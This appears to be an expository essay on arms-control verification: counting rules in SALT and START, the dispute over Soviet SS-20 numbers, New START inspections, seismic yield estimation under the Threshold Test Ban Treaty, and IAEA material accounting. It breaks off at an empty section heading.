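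These numbers could be well below the actual number of weapons. SALT II would have allowed existing types of bomber to carry up to 20 long-range cruise missiles, twice the American figure in START I. A bomber loaded with a dozen nuclear bombs still counted as one warhead, so a country that wanted to keep more weapons than the headline limit had good reason to put them on bombers. Nitze thought the choice of counting rules could change an agreement's effect, since a treaty that looked equal might undercount the weapons one side mainly relied on.

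The missile numbers were more accurate but less flexible. Each side could lower the attributed numbers on some of its missiles, by up to 1,250 warheads in all. A side that removed more than two warheads from a missile usually had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one, so that it could not easily put the warheads back. Even so, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that US intelligence would have less than high confidence in how many warheads some Soviet missiles carried. The treaty's limit did not depend on knowing these numbers exactly, although a country that secretly loaded extra warheads would still have broken it.

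### How many SS-20s

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet weapon that most worried Western Europe was the SS-20, a vehicle-mounted missile with three warheads. This time the parties had to count missiles as well as launchers, including those in storage.

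The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987) lists both sides' missiles as of 1 November 1987 by base, with map coordinates. The entries for 48 SS-20 operating bases add up to 405 missiles, one for each launcher. The memorandum also lists 650 second stages of intermediate-range missiles for the Soviet Union, and both governments took 650 as the declared Soviet stock of SS-20s. About 245 of the missiles were therefore not at the operating bases.

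US intelligence had watched the SS-20 launchers closely. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts* quotes a State Department official who said in 1985 that the United States still counted 441, and Washington still used that number when the treaty was nearly finished. The Soviet list put 36 fewer at operating bases, but it also included 124 non-deployed launchers of intermediate-range missiles, which could easily account for the difference. US intelligence knew less about the stored missiles. It had expected the Soviet Union to declare at least 2,000 warheads across all the missiles under discussion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The Soviet Union declared more than 2,900, and some US officials guessed that it had more reloads and spares than they had thought.

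For the SS-20 itself, the American agencies did not agree with one another. The journalist Peter Samuel described their estimates in the *New York City Tribune* in February 1988, in an article that survives in the CIA's file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988):

| Estimate | SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550–600 |
| Soviet declaration | 650 |
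| CIA and State Department, after the declaration | 700 |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, 1988 | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000–1,200 |

Samuel's sources were unnamed. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms* reports similar estimates. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate was about 1,000, and the CIA's were consistently lower and closer to the Soviet figure.

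The high estimates came from multiplying the launcher count by an assumed number of missiles. Samuel writes that the Pentagon had always assumed at least one reload per launcher and added 200 to 300 missiles in storage. With 441 launchers and one reload each, that gives 1,082 to 1,182 missiles, almost exactly the Defense Intelligence Agency's range. He also mentions analysts who had seen signs of five missiles per launcher, which would mean about 2,200. The Soviet declaration works out to 1.6 missiles per deployed launcher. The agencies could agree closely on the number of launchers and still disagree by hundreds of missiles, because satellites could not observe how many missiles there were per launcher. Western estimates of Soviet troops had the same weakness when analysts assumed a standard strength for every division.

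Samuel took the rise in the CIA's estimate as a sign that the agency thought the Soviet declaration largely honest. But if the CIA raised its estimate because of the declaration, the new estimate was not an independent check on it. The original estimate is better evidence. The Soviet figure was above its range, and a country that has promised to destroy all its missiles gains nothing by declaring too many, so the figure is hard to explain as a lie aimed at the CIA. The declaration could still have been a lie if the true stock was 1,000.

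Samuel also reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Leonard Perroots, to lower his estimate, and that Perroots refused because he had no new intelligence to justify a change. If this is right, it shows that a government that wants a treaty may press its analysts to agree with the other side, which is one risk of checking a declaration against a secret estimate.

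Helms used the disagreement against the treaty. In January 1988 he released an analysis arguing that if American estimates of around 1,000 were correct, the Soviet Union was already in violation (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1988). He then asked Reagan to have the Senate stop work on the treaty until the agencies had settled the number. Administration officials answered that the CIA's lower estimate supported the Soviet figure and that a few hidden missiles would not matter much. Edward Rowny, an arms-control adviser to Reagan, told senators that without flight tests the Soviet Union could not stay confident in such missiles for more than a few years.

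Nitze had conceded in his December speech that inspectors could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had no hidden SS-20s. Only a right to inspect any place at any time, without refusal, would offer hope of that, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on its own territory. But he argued that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train crews to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns* describes a House Intelligence Committee study that gave the treaty's critics some official support. The study, released shortly before the signing, found that US surveillance had gaps in monitoring large stocks of undeployed missiles.

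The inspectors could verify a good deal. They counted the missiles at declared sites, watched the Soviet Union destroy them, and could return to former bases at short notice. Each country also posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 and checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans did the same at Votkinsk, a town near the Urals that was closed to foreigners and had made the SS-20. The Senate insisted on these inspection rights. The Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty in Trouble* reports that in May 1988 two leading senators asked to delay the vote until the governments had resolved a dispute over on-site inspection.

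The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* (Richter) reports that both countries had destroyed everything it covered within three years. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) dates the elimination of the last of 654 SS-20s by the Soviet Union to May 1991. The eliminations showed that the CIA's original estimate had been too low, but not whether the Defense Intelligence Agency's had been too high, because seeing 654 missiles destroyed establishes only that there were at least 654.

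The total number of missiles mattered less under a ban than it would have under a ceiling. After June 1991, a single SS-20 anywhere in the Soviet Union would have been a violation, however many there had been before. Under a ceiling of 300, for example, an observer who saw one could not have told whether the limit had been exceeded without knowing how many others there were. Nitze gave this as the reason START, which limited weapons instead of banning them, needed more monitoring.

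### The New START routine

The last treaty in the series, New START, took effect in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. For missiles, the negotiators replaced attributed numbers with a count of the warheads each one actually carried. They kept an attributed number for bombers, counting each as one warhead. The more accurate missile count required the parties to give each other much more information.

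Twice a year, each government gave the other a database of its own forces by type and location, current as of 1 March or 1 September. Between these exchanges, it sent notifications of changes, usually within five days, such as a missile's move to another base or a bomber's conversion or destruction. Every missile and heavy bomber kept a unique identifying code throughout its life, and the receiving government could use the codes in the notifications to track each weapon's movements.

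Each side could then make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. It had to give at least 32 hours' notice, but its team named the base only after arriving in the country. The hosts had to stop moving weapons at that base and tell the inspectors how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors picked a missile, and the hosts opened it. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them. The governments could raise any mismatch in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a successor to the commission of 1972.

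Ten such inspections a year covered only a small sample of the missiles, but they made cheating risky. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared and inspectors chose at random, ten inspections would find at least one of them about 65% of the time. Over three years, the chance would rise to about 96%. Inspectors would be much less likely to catch a handful of overloaded missiles, but so few would also matter less.

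The identifiers helped with the kind of hidden stock that had caused the argument over the SS-20. If inspectors found a missile whose code was not in the data base, they had evidence of a violation even without knowing the total number of missiles. A government could still keep undeclared missiles in a warehouse, but if it brought them to a declared base, it risked an inspector finding an unlisted code.

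### Public declarations and private estimates

From SALT II to New START, each government declared only its own forces. The other compared the declaration with its own estimate, which it did not have to publish. In 1979 the United States signed a document that listed 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers, and Moscow did not learn from it what American analysts had counted or how sure they were. In the troop talks, by contrast, the West had published its estimate of Eastern forces first, so the East could hardly move toward the Western number without seeming to admit that its own was false.

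A government that keeps its estimate private protects its satellites and informants, and it can accept a small discrepancy without having to defend the decision in public. Secrecy also makes cheating harder, because a government that knew the other side's estimate could declare a false figure to match it. Without the estimate, a cheating government has to guess which of its weapons the other side has already seen, and detailed declarations give it many more chances to guess wrong. The Soviet Union could have invented a total for the SS-20 more safely than entries for 48 bases that the United States had been photographing for years.

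The method depends on how accurate the private estimate is. The American count of SS-20 launchers was accurate enough to expose a serious lie, but agencies' estimates of the missile stock ranged from 550 to 1,200, so almost any declaration in between would have agreed with one agency's estimate and contradicted another's. Officials also leaked the estimates as soon as the treaty reached the Senate, and senators had to judge the Soviet declaration by numbers that the government would neither confirm nor explain.

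### The end of the exchange

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, although data exchanges and notifications continued. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspectors back in. By then neither government had inspected the other's missiles in person for more than two years, and each was checking the other's declarations against its own satellite images and earlier records.

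In its last declaration, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads as of 1 September 2022, one below the limit. The United States declared 1,420. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government promised to stay within the limits. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and then its notifications. The United States still published its overall total of 1,419 warheads for March 2023, but Russia did not publish its own.

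In its report to Congress on the treaty for 2024, the State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of it. The department had to rely on an estimate because it lacked a new declaration and the ten inspections it could have used to check the declared number. If a country is one warhead below the limit, an estimate with an error margin of even 20 warheads cannot show whether it is complying. The records of individual missiles also went out of date because nobody was reporting their movements any more.

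In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. His offer did not include data exchanges or inspections, so neither side would have gained a new way to check the other's numbers. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, with no successor ready to provide for data exchanges. A separate 1988 agreement requires each country to announce launches of its long-range ballistic missiles at least a day in advance, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe it. A government learns from these notices when a missile will fly, but not how many others the country has or how many warheads they carry.

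## Nuclear test yields and the 150-kiloton limit

Inspectors under New START could count the warheads on an open missile, but a government has to infer the *yield* of another country's underground nuclear test from effects such as earth tremors. Yield is the energy the explosion releases. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a yield limit in 1974. For most of the next sixteen years they disagreed about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it, largely because American analysts estimated Soviet yields with a formula based on tests in Nevada.

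President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A kiloton is about the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, fixed by convention at a trillion calories. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the two delegations had to leave the number blank in the draft for the leaders to fill in at the summit.

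*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US arms-control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because he had learned overnight that the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismic stations could readily have monitored any of the three levels. Van der Vink and Paine think Washington most likely chose 150 because it interfered least with American weapons work. A limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage in large tests. Large explosions in Nevada caused damage in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an Arctic site where it was thought to have tested up to about 3,000 kilotons.

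Until the limit took effect on 31 March 1976, both countries could test their next generation of large warheads, and the new American designs had yields two to seven times the limit. Each government then assumed that the other already had the data it needed, so errors in measuring later tests seemed less important at first. The Soviet Union similarly used the time before it signed the CFE Treaty to move tanks beyond the Urals.

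### How a tremor becomes a yield

In the 1970s, American analysts relied on the P wave, which travels through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. It usually reaches a station first, and instruments can detect it thousands of kilometres from even a small explosion. At each station, the analysts measured the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds and divided it by the duration of one wave cycle. They took the logarithm of the result, added a correction for distance and averaged the figures from many stations to get the explosion's seismic magnitude.

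To convert magnitude into yield, they used a straight-line relation:

magnitude = a + b log(yield)

The yield is in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The analysts found *a* and *b* from explosions whose yields they knew, mainly American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The US government classified its values, but if *b* is 0.75, doubling the yield adds about 0.23 to the magnitude, whether from 10 to 20 kilotons or from 150 to 300. An error of 0.23 in the magnitude therefore doubles or halves the estimated yield.

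The constant *a* is the magnitude that a one-kiloton explosion would produce, because the logarithm of one is zero. It depends on the geology of the test site. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, and perhaps partly molten, because the region is geologically young and still deforming. This rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and an analyst who uses the Nevada value of *a* for both sites will overestimate the yield of every Soviet test by the same factor.

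American seismologists had seen this error in a U.S. test. In 1965 the United States set off LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton explosion, on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The negotiators of 1974 knew that geology affected yield estimates. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* describes a protocol under which the two governments would confine tests to designated sites and exchange data on the rock there, including its density and water content. They would also exchange the yields of certain tests for calibration, two for each geologically distinct area according to Van der Vink and Paine. With these yields, analysts could have calculated *a* for Kazakhstan directly.

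However, the two countries were due to exchange calibration data only after both had ratified the treaty. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban on testing. The Senate also twice failed to finish ratifying it, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. These doubts therefore helped delay the exchange of data that would have reduced them. The governments exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

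Even an early exchange might not have convinced everyone. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Executive Summary* notes that the treaty gave neither side a way to verify the other's declared yields. Suppose the Soviet Union had set off a 150-kiloton calibration shot and declared it as 100 kilotons. American analysts would then have set *a* too high and underestimated every later yield by a third. A 225-kiloton test would have appeared to be exactly at the limit.

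### What a factor of two meant

US officials described their estimates of Soviet yields as accurate to within a factor of two. If the true yield was 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. They stated the margin as a factor because a given error in seismic magnitude changes the estimated yield by the same factor whatever the size of the explosion. Such an error is called log-normal because the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve. About 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so a factor of two corresponds to a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.96, or 0.354, in the natural logarithm of the yield.

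A Soviet test with a true yield of 110 kilotons would be estimated at more than 150 only if the estimate were too high by a factor of more than 1.36. The natural logarithm of 1.36 is about 0.31, or 0.88 standard deviations, and an error at least that large in that direction occurs about 19 percent of the time. If the United States had objected whenever an estimate passed 150 kilotons, it would have objected wrongly to roughly one in five such tests.

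To keep false alarms to 5 percent for a test at exactly 150 kilotons, the action level has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the limit. This comes to 150 × e^(1.645 × 0.354), or about 268 kilotons. The table repeats the calculation for more accurate methods, assuming none is biased.

| Accuracy at 95% | 110 kt test reads above 150 kt | Action level for 5% false alarms at 150 kt | 200 kt test reads below action level | 300 kt test reads below action level |
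|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 19% | 268 kt | 80% | 38% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 7% | 211 kt | 60% | 4% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 1% | 187 kt | 31% | less than 0.1% |

With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a single test at twice the legal limit would escape notice more than a third of the time. But developing a warhead of that yield would probably take several tests. If a country set off ten at 200 kilotons and the errors were independent, at least one would read above 268 kilotons about 90 percent of the time. But a country that tested ten times at exactly 150 kilotons would also have a 40 percent chance of at least one reading that high. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore recommends judging compliance by the whole pattern of tests.

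According to van der Vink and Paine, the Nixon and Ford administrations had reasoned in much the same way. Both administrations expected to detect a sustained programme of tests above the limit, and thought a single test whose yield was not measured accurately would bring too little military benefit to matter. They considered yield estimates accurate to within a factor of two adequate.

At that time, "a factor of two" also described a less accurate system. Van der Vink and Paine point out that officials originally quoted it at 90 percent confidence and only later at 95. Under the log-normal assumption, a factor of two at 90 percent is about 2.3 at 95 percent, though they put it at about 2.5. The administrations that negotiated the treaty had therefore accepted wider margins than those their successors called inadequate. By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, the range for a method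 accurate to a factor of two at 50 percent confidence is much the same as the range for a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 at 95 percent.

In 1987 Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the formal talks on test limits, told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine accept the range but object to treating it as an opportunity to cheat, because a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less only once in 40 attempts and would be just as likely to be measured above 600.

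### One or two slight breaches a year

Weapon designers could not predict the exact yield of their own explosions. Soviet negotiators raised this in the spring of 1974 and suggested an understanding about mistakes. The two sides discussed it again that autumn and in the spring of 1976, and the US government included the agreed text in the papers it sent to the Senate in July 1976.

In the understanding, which FAS reproduces in full, both parties promised to make every effort to comply with the limit, but recognised that uncertain yield predictions might lead to slight, unintended breaches. One or two a year would not count as violations, but they would be a cause for concern, and either party could ask for consultations about them. Officials and analysts came to call this provision the "whoops" clause. The United States told the Soviet Union separately that it would review each breach to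 make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

Under the understanding, a test slightly over 150 kilotons would entitle the other side to an explanation but would not count as a violation of the treaty, as exceeding a limit usually does. One government could therefore ask about a test without accusing the other of breaking the treaty, and the other could admit a mistake without admitting a violation.

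The parties did not define "slight" in kilotons. The understanding also covered only errors in the tester's prediction, not the much larger errors in the other side's measurement. If a country carried out ten tests a year at exactly 150 kilotons, an observer with an unbiased method would expect about five readings over the limit. The observer could not compare those five readings with an allowance of one or two, because the allowance applied to true yields. Unlike the error rules for nuclear material, the understanding did not specify how far a reading should exceed the limit before anyone acted on it.

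### Nevada's formula and Kazakhstan's rock

The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which operates the US seismic network for monitoring test-ban treaties, began reporting Soviet yields significantly above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect in 1976. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government strongly rejected the claims. In 1977 the center's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for the difference between the test sites. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating the yield of a Soviet test.

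Seismologists could estimate the full correction without visiting Kazakhstan. Some seismic waves run along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock far below Nevada. Among explosions that produced equally strong surface waves, P-wave magnitudes were about 0.3 to 0.4 higher for the Soviet sites than for Nevada. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity in the western United States also pointed to unusually hot rock.

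If *b* is 0.75, a correction of 0.35 divides the estimated yield by about 2.9, and half that correction divides it by about 1.7. A Soviet test at 150 kilotons would be estimated at about 440 kilotons on average with no correction, and about 257 with half the correction. The remaining bias would raise the false-alarm rate at an action level of 268 kilotons from 5 percent to about 45 percent. With the same bias, a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 would flag about 99 percent of tests at the limit, using its own action level of 187 kilotons.

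The panel's caution was reasonable, but it should have been applied to the action level, not the yield estimate. If analysts feared missing a violation, they could have used the best available correction and recommended a lower action level. Policymakers would then have seen how many false alarms they were accepting to reduce that risk. Because the panel adjusted the estimate instead, policymakers received a number that looked like a neutral measurement.

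The government increased its correction several times over the following decade as new evidence came in, but it kept accusing the Soviet Union of violations. In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. William Burns, the director of the arms-control agency, repeated the finding in June 1988 and said the evidence had grown stronger. Asked to explain, he said the United States considered violations likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Van der Vink and Paine object that he was treating uncertainty about the measurements as evidence of guilt.

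Many seismologists disagreed with the administration. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey and Gerald Marsh of Argonne National Laboratory attributed overestimates of Soviet yields and incorrect claims of cheating to a failure to account properly for the differences between the sites. Lynn Sykes, a geologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues applied a correction of 0.35 to the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Their P-wave estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. The average fell to 150 when they also used surface waves where available.

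Sykes and his colleagues chose 0.35 to make the P-wave data consistent with the surface-wave data, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Picking the six largest explosions biases the result against the Soviet Union, because the tests with the highest readings are likely to include some whose errors happened to be upward. Their true yields were probably a little lower than the estimates.

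Depending on the method used, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it, so treating the Soviet estimates as proof of cheating would have meant accusing the United States too. The Office of Technology Assessment found all the estimates consistent, at the 90 percent confidence level, with true yields of 150 kilotons or less.

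Critics of the Soviet Union also pointed out that its largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. They inferred that the earlier tests had been at the limit and the later ones above it. But the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests from the Arctic site to Kazakhstan, or stayed well below the limit at first. As evidence against cheating, the Office of Technology Assessment also cites a 1987 Soviet offer to let American scientists calibrate the Kazakhstan site. Analysts could apply the calibration to seismic records they already held, which would have helped them prove any past cheating.

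Some of the published defence of Soviet compliance came from people who worked together. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Sykes sat on its advisory panel and Evernden took part in its workshops. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had organised its own seismic monitoring of the Soviet site. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designed nuclear weapons, so it was harder to suspect of favouring a test ban. Milo Nordyke, who led its treaty verification programme, told a Senate committee in February 1987 that the laboratory's statistical studies had found the Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

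The administration had a fair point that seismologists were estimating Soviet yields without hard data from the Soviet site, but it turned down chances to collect some. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan. By then the Natural Resources Defense Council had agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations around the Kazakhstan site. Under the same agreement, the Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size so scientists could calibrate their instruments.

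### CORRTEX, the cable in the ground

Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaty so that yields would be measured with an American technique called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb's shaft and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it from the bottom up. Instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens. Larger explosions drive faster shock waves, so analysts can calculate the yield from that speed.

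The administration predicted in 1986 that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites for explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock where Americans had tested before. It based the prediction on four experiments with this arrangement in Nevada. Officials often left out the condition about rock when they compared CORRTEX with seismic methods in public.

They also called CORRTEX a direct measurement, but analysts still have to infer the yield from the movement of rock. For a bomb at a depth of about 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance to the cable's crushing point changes an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. Analysts also have to choose which few milliseconds of data to use. The American Piledriver explosion, in granite, had a known yield of 62 kilotons. Using a 4.5-millisecond stretch of the record gives an average estimate of 110 kilotons,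 while using a 3.7-millisecond stretch gives 60. Analysts know which stretch to choose only from earlier tests in similar rock, so CORRTEX needs calibration as well.

Seismologists could estimate yields more accurately by combining different kinds of wave. In Nevada, P waves alone gave yields to within a factor of 1.45, a regional wave called Lg to within 1.74, and a measure based on surface waves to within 2.13. Because the errors were independent, government researchers could reduce the factor to 1.33 by combining all three and giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the same approach would be accurate to a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 in Kazakhstan without calibration and about 1.3 with it. Once the site was calibrated, the approach would match the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX without foreign equipment at each test.

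Some supporters of CORRTEX may have had another reason to prefer it. The technique works only when the host country announces a test and lets others drill beside it, so it cannot detect secret explosions and would be useless for monitoring a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw these limitations as virtues because they slowed progress towards a ban. This motive is central to Van der Vink and Paine's explanation of the whole dispute. They have less evidence on why Moscow accepted CORRTEX. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that negotiators did not want to offend Washington while they sought treaties on strategic and conventional forces. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapon designers also hoped to avoid a complete ban.

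### The Joint Verification Experiment

In July 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that each country use both methods to measure a nuclear test on the other's territory. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva that November, and the US secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister endorsed the plan in December. Scientists from each country visited the other's test site in January 1988 to prepare. The two governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment later that year, with one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan.

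Using both methods at once would help settle the argument over the site correction. CORRTEX would estimate the yield without depending on how well the deep rock transmitted seismic waves. Seismologists could compare that estimate with the magnitude recorded at distant stations and work out *a* for the site. Each country would also take part in measuring the other's explosion, so it would no longer have to accept a declared yield on trust.

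Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans use CORRTEX to measure a US nuclear test. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX put the yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The US government had promoted CORRTEX and called seismic monitoring inadequate, yet on these figures only CORRTEX put the US test over the treaty's limit. The State Department announced that the explosion had conformed to the limit, and the chief US negotiator, Paul Robinson, said it had been "clearly below" it.

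When an American test measured slightly over 150 kilotons, US officials treated the excess as a measurement error, as seismologists had been urging them to do with Soviet tests. The results do not show that CORRTEX failed, because a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 would read 155 kilotons or more about 22 percent of the time if the true yield was 140. One explosion also does not prove that the Soviet seismologists had the better method, especially as TASS had an interest in saying so.

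The public learned much less about the Soviet explosion. The Soviet Union gave the United States the explosion's yield and, as part of the ratification process, the yields of five earlier tests. The US government refused to release any of the six. An American researcher testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him Moscow was willing to publish the experiment's data and that the US delegation had refused. The former US ambassador to the talks declared that the two sides had never agreed on a release. The Natural Resources Defense Council and a lawyers' group sued under the Freedom of Information Act, but the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved. As a result, outside seismologists did not have the six yields that the US government could use to check its correction for Kazakhstan.

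They got a partial substitute in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests in Kazakhstan. Seismologists had Lg readings from an array in Norway for four of the more recent tests, and van der Vink and Paine found that all four agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. This supports the claim that seismic stations could match the accuracy of CORRTEX. But four tests are a small sample, and they cannot rule out deception, because the readings would have tracked the published yields just as closely if Soviet officials had understated all four by the same fraction.

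The official American position softened after the experiment. In its first report to Congress on Soviet compliance, in February 1990, the Bush administration no longer called violations likely, and said only that "past evidence suggested" that a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. This wording left open the possibility that Americans had misinterpreted the evidence, but the administration did not withdraw the earlier accusations.

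### The 1990 protocol

In June 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol to replace the one from 1974. The checks on each test depended on its planned yield. The protocol provided for on-site inspection of any test planned above 35 kilotons. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, it also provided for seismic monitoring and for measuring the yield with a buried cable, as in CORRTEX.

Measurement error helps to explain why the protocol required less intrusive checks for small tests. Even with the old factor-of-two uncertainty, a 50-kiloton test would be measured above 150 kilotons only about once in 1,000 attempts, so distant stations could confirm quite reliably that it was legal. A test planned at 140 kilotons left almost no room for error, so it was worth the effort to drill and send foreign teams there.

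These duties depended on the planned yield that the testing country declared. The parties could accept this because distant stations outside that country's control would have exposed a large lie. If a government had announced a 30-kiloton test to keep inspectors away and then set off 160 kilotons, a method accurate to a factor of two would have put the yield at 35 kilotons or less only about once in 100,000 attempts. A smaller lie, such as declaring 45 kilotons for a test of 60, could have avoided the cable but would not have broken the limit.

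The Senate unanimously consented to the treaty on 25 September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the United States never used the new protocol to measure a Soviet explosion.

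## Measurement error in nuclear material accounting

The US–Soviet understanding on test yields never defined a "slight" breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear plants for missing plutonium and uranium, has to be more exact. Before it tests a plant's accounts, it decides how many false alarms it will accept, which determines how large a discrepancy it will treat as significant.

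The IAEA uses these checks, which it calls *safeguards*, to try to detect any government that takes material out of peaceful use to make a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities.

A state first declares what nuclear material it has, and this initial report is the baseline. The operator of each plant then records all material that enters or leaves, and takes stock, usually once a year. Each closing stock becomes the opening stock for the next period, so the accounts continue to depend on the first declaration. If a state leaves some plutonium out of that declaration and never brings it into a declared plant, the accounts can still balance perfectly in every later period.

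### Why the accounts rarely balance

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) gives the equation for a plant's balance, which in words is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds 570 kg, then 30 kg is unaccounted for. If the operator finds 610 kg, the unaccounted-for amount is minus 10 kg, an apparent gain.

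A site that handles plutonium only in countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, should have a plutonium balance of exactly zero, and any other result points to a mistake or a loss. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, so the operator can't count items and has to weigh liquids and powders, take samples and analyse them. Some plutonium also sticks to equipment or leaves with the waste. The balance is therefore rarely zero, even when nobody has taken anything.

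The operator combines the errors of all these measurements into a standard deviation for the whole balance. The IAEA generally treats a balance as statistically significant when it lies more than two or three standard deviations from zero, depending on how many false alarms it will accept. A significant result means measurement error is an unlikely explanation, but it does not show where the material went.

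The IAEA compares possible losses with a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. These figures allow for unavoidable losses in manufacture, but critics think they are too high. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council that a weapon needs between 1 and 6 kg of plutonium, depending on its yield and its designers' skill.

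A government that wants to steal plutonium from its own plant can record its measurements honestly and hope that inspectors will attribute the shortfall to measurement error. Poor measurements make this easier, so safeguards agreements require operators to measure to the latest international standards or an equivalent quality. The government could also falsify the records so that they balance. Inspectors can detect that only by measuring containers themselves and comparing the results with the operator's figures.

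Inspectors don't have to measure every container. Suppose a store has 400 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and somebody has emptied four of them, taking 8 kg. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors need to check 64 cans for a 50 percent chance of finding at least one empty, or 176 cans for a 90 percent chance. But a thief could also get 8 kg by taking 20 grams from every can. Inspectors might miss that however many cans they checked, because each would be only 1 percent short.

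### Eight kilograms in eight tonnes

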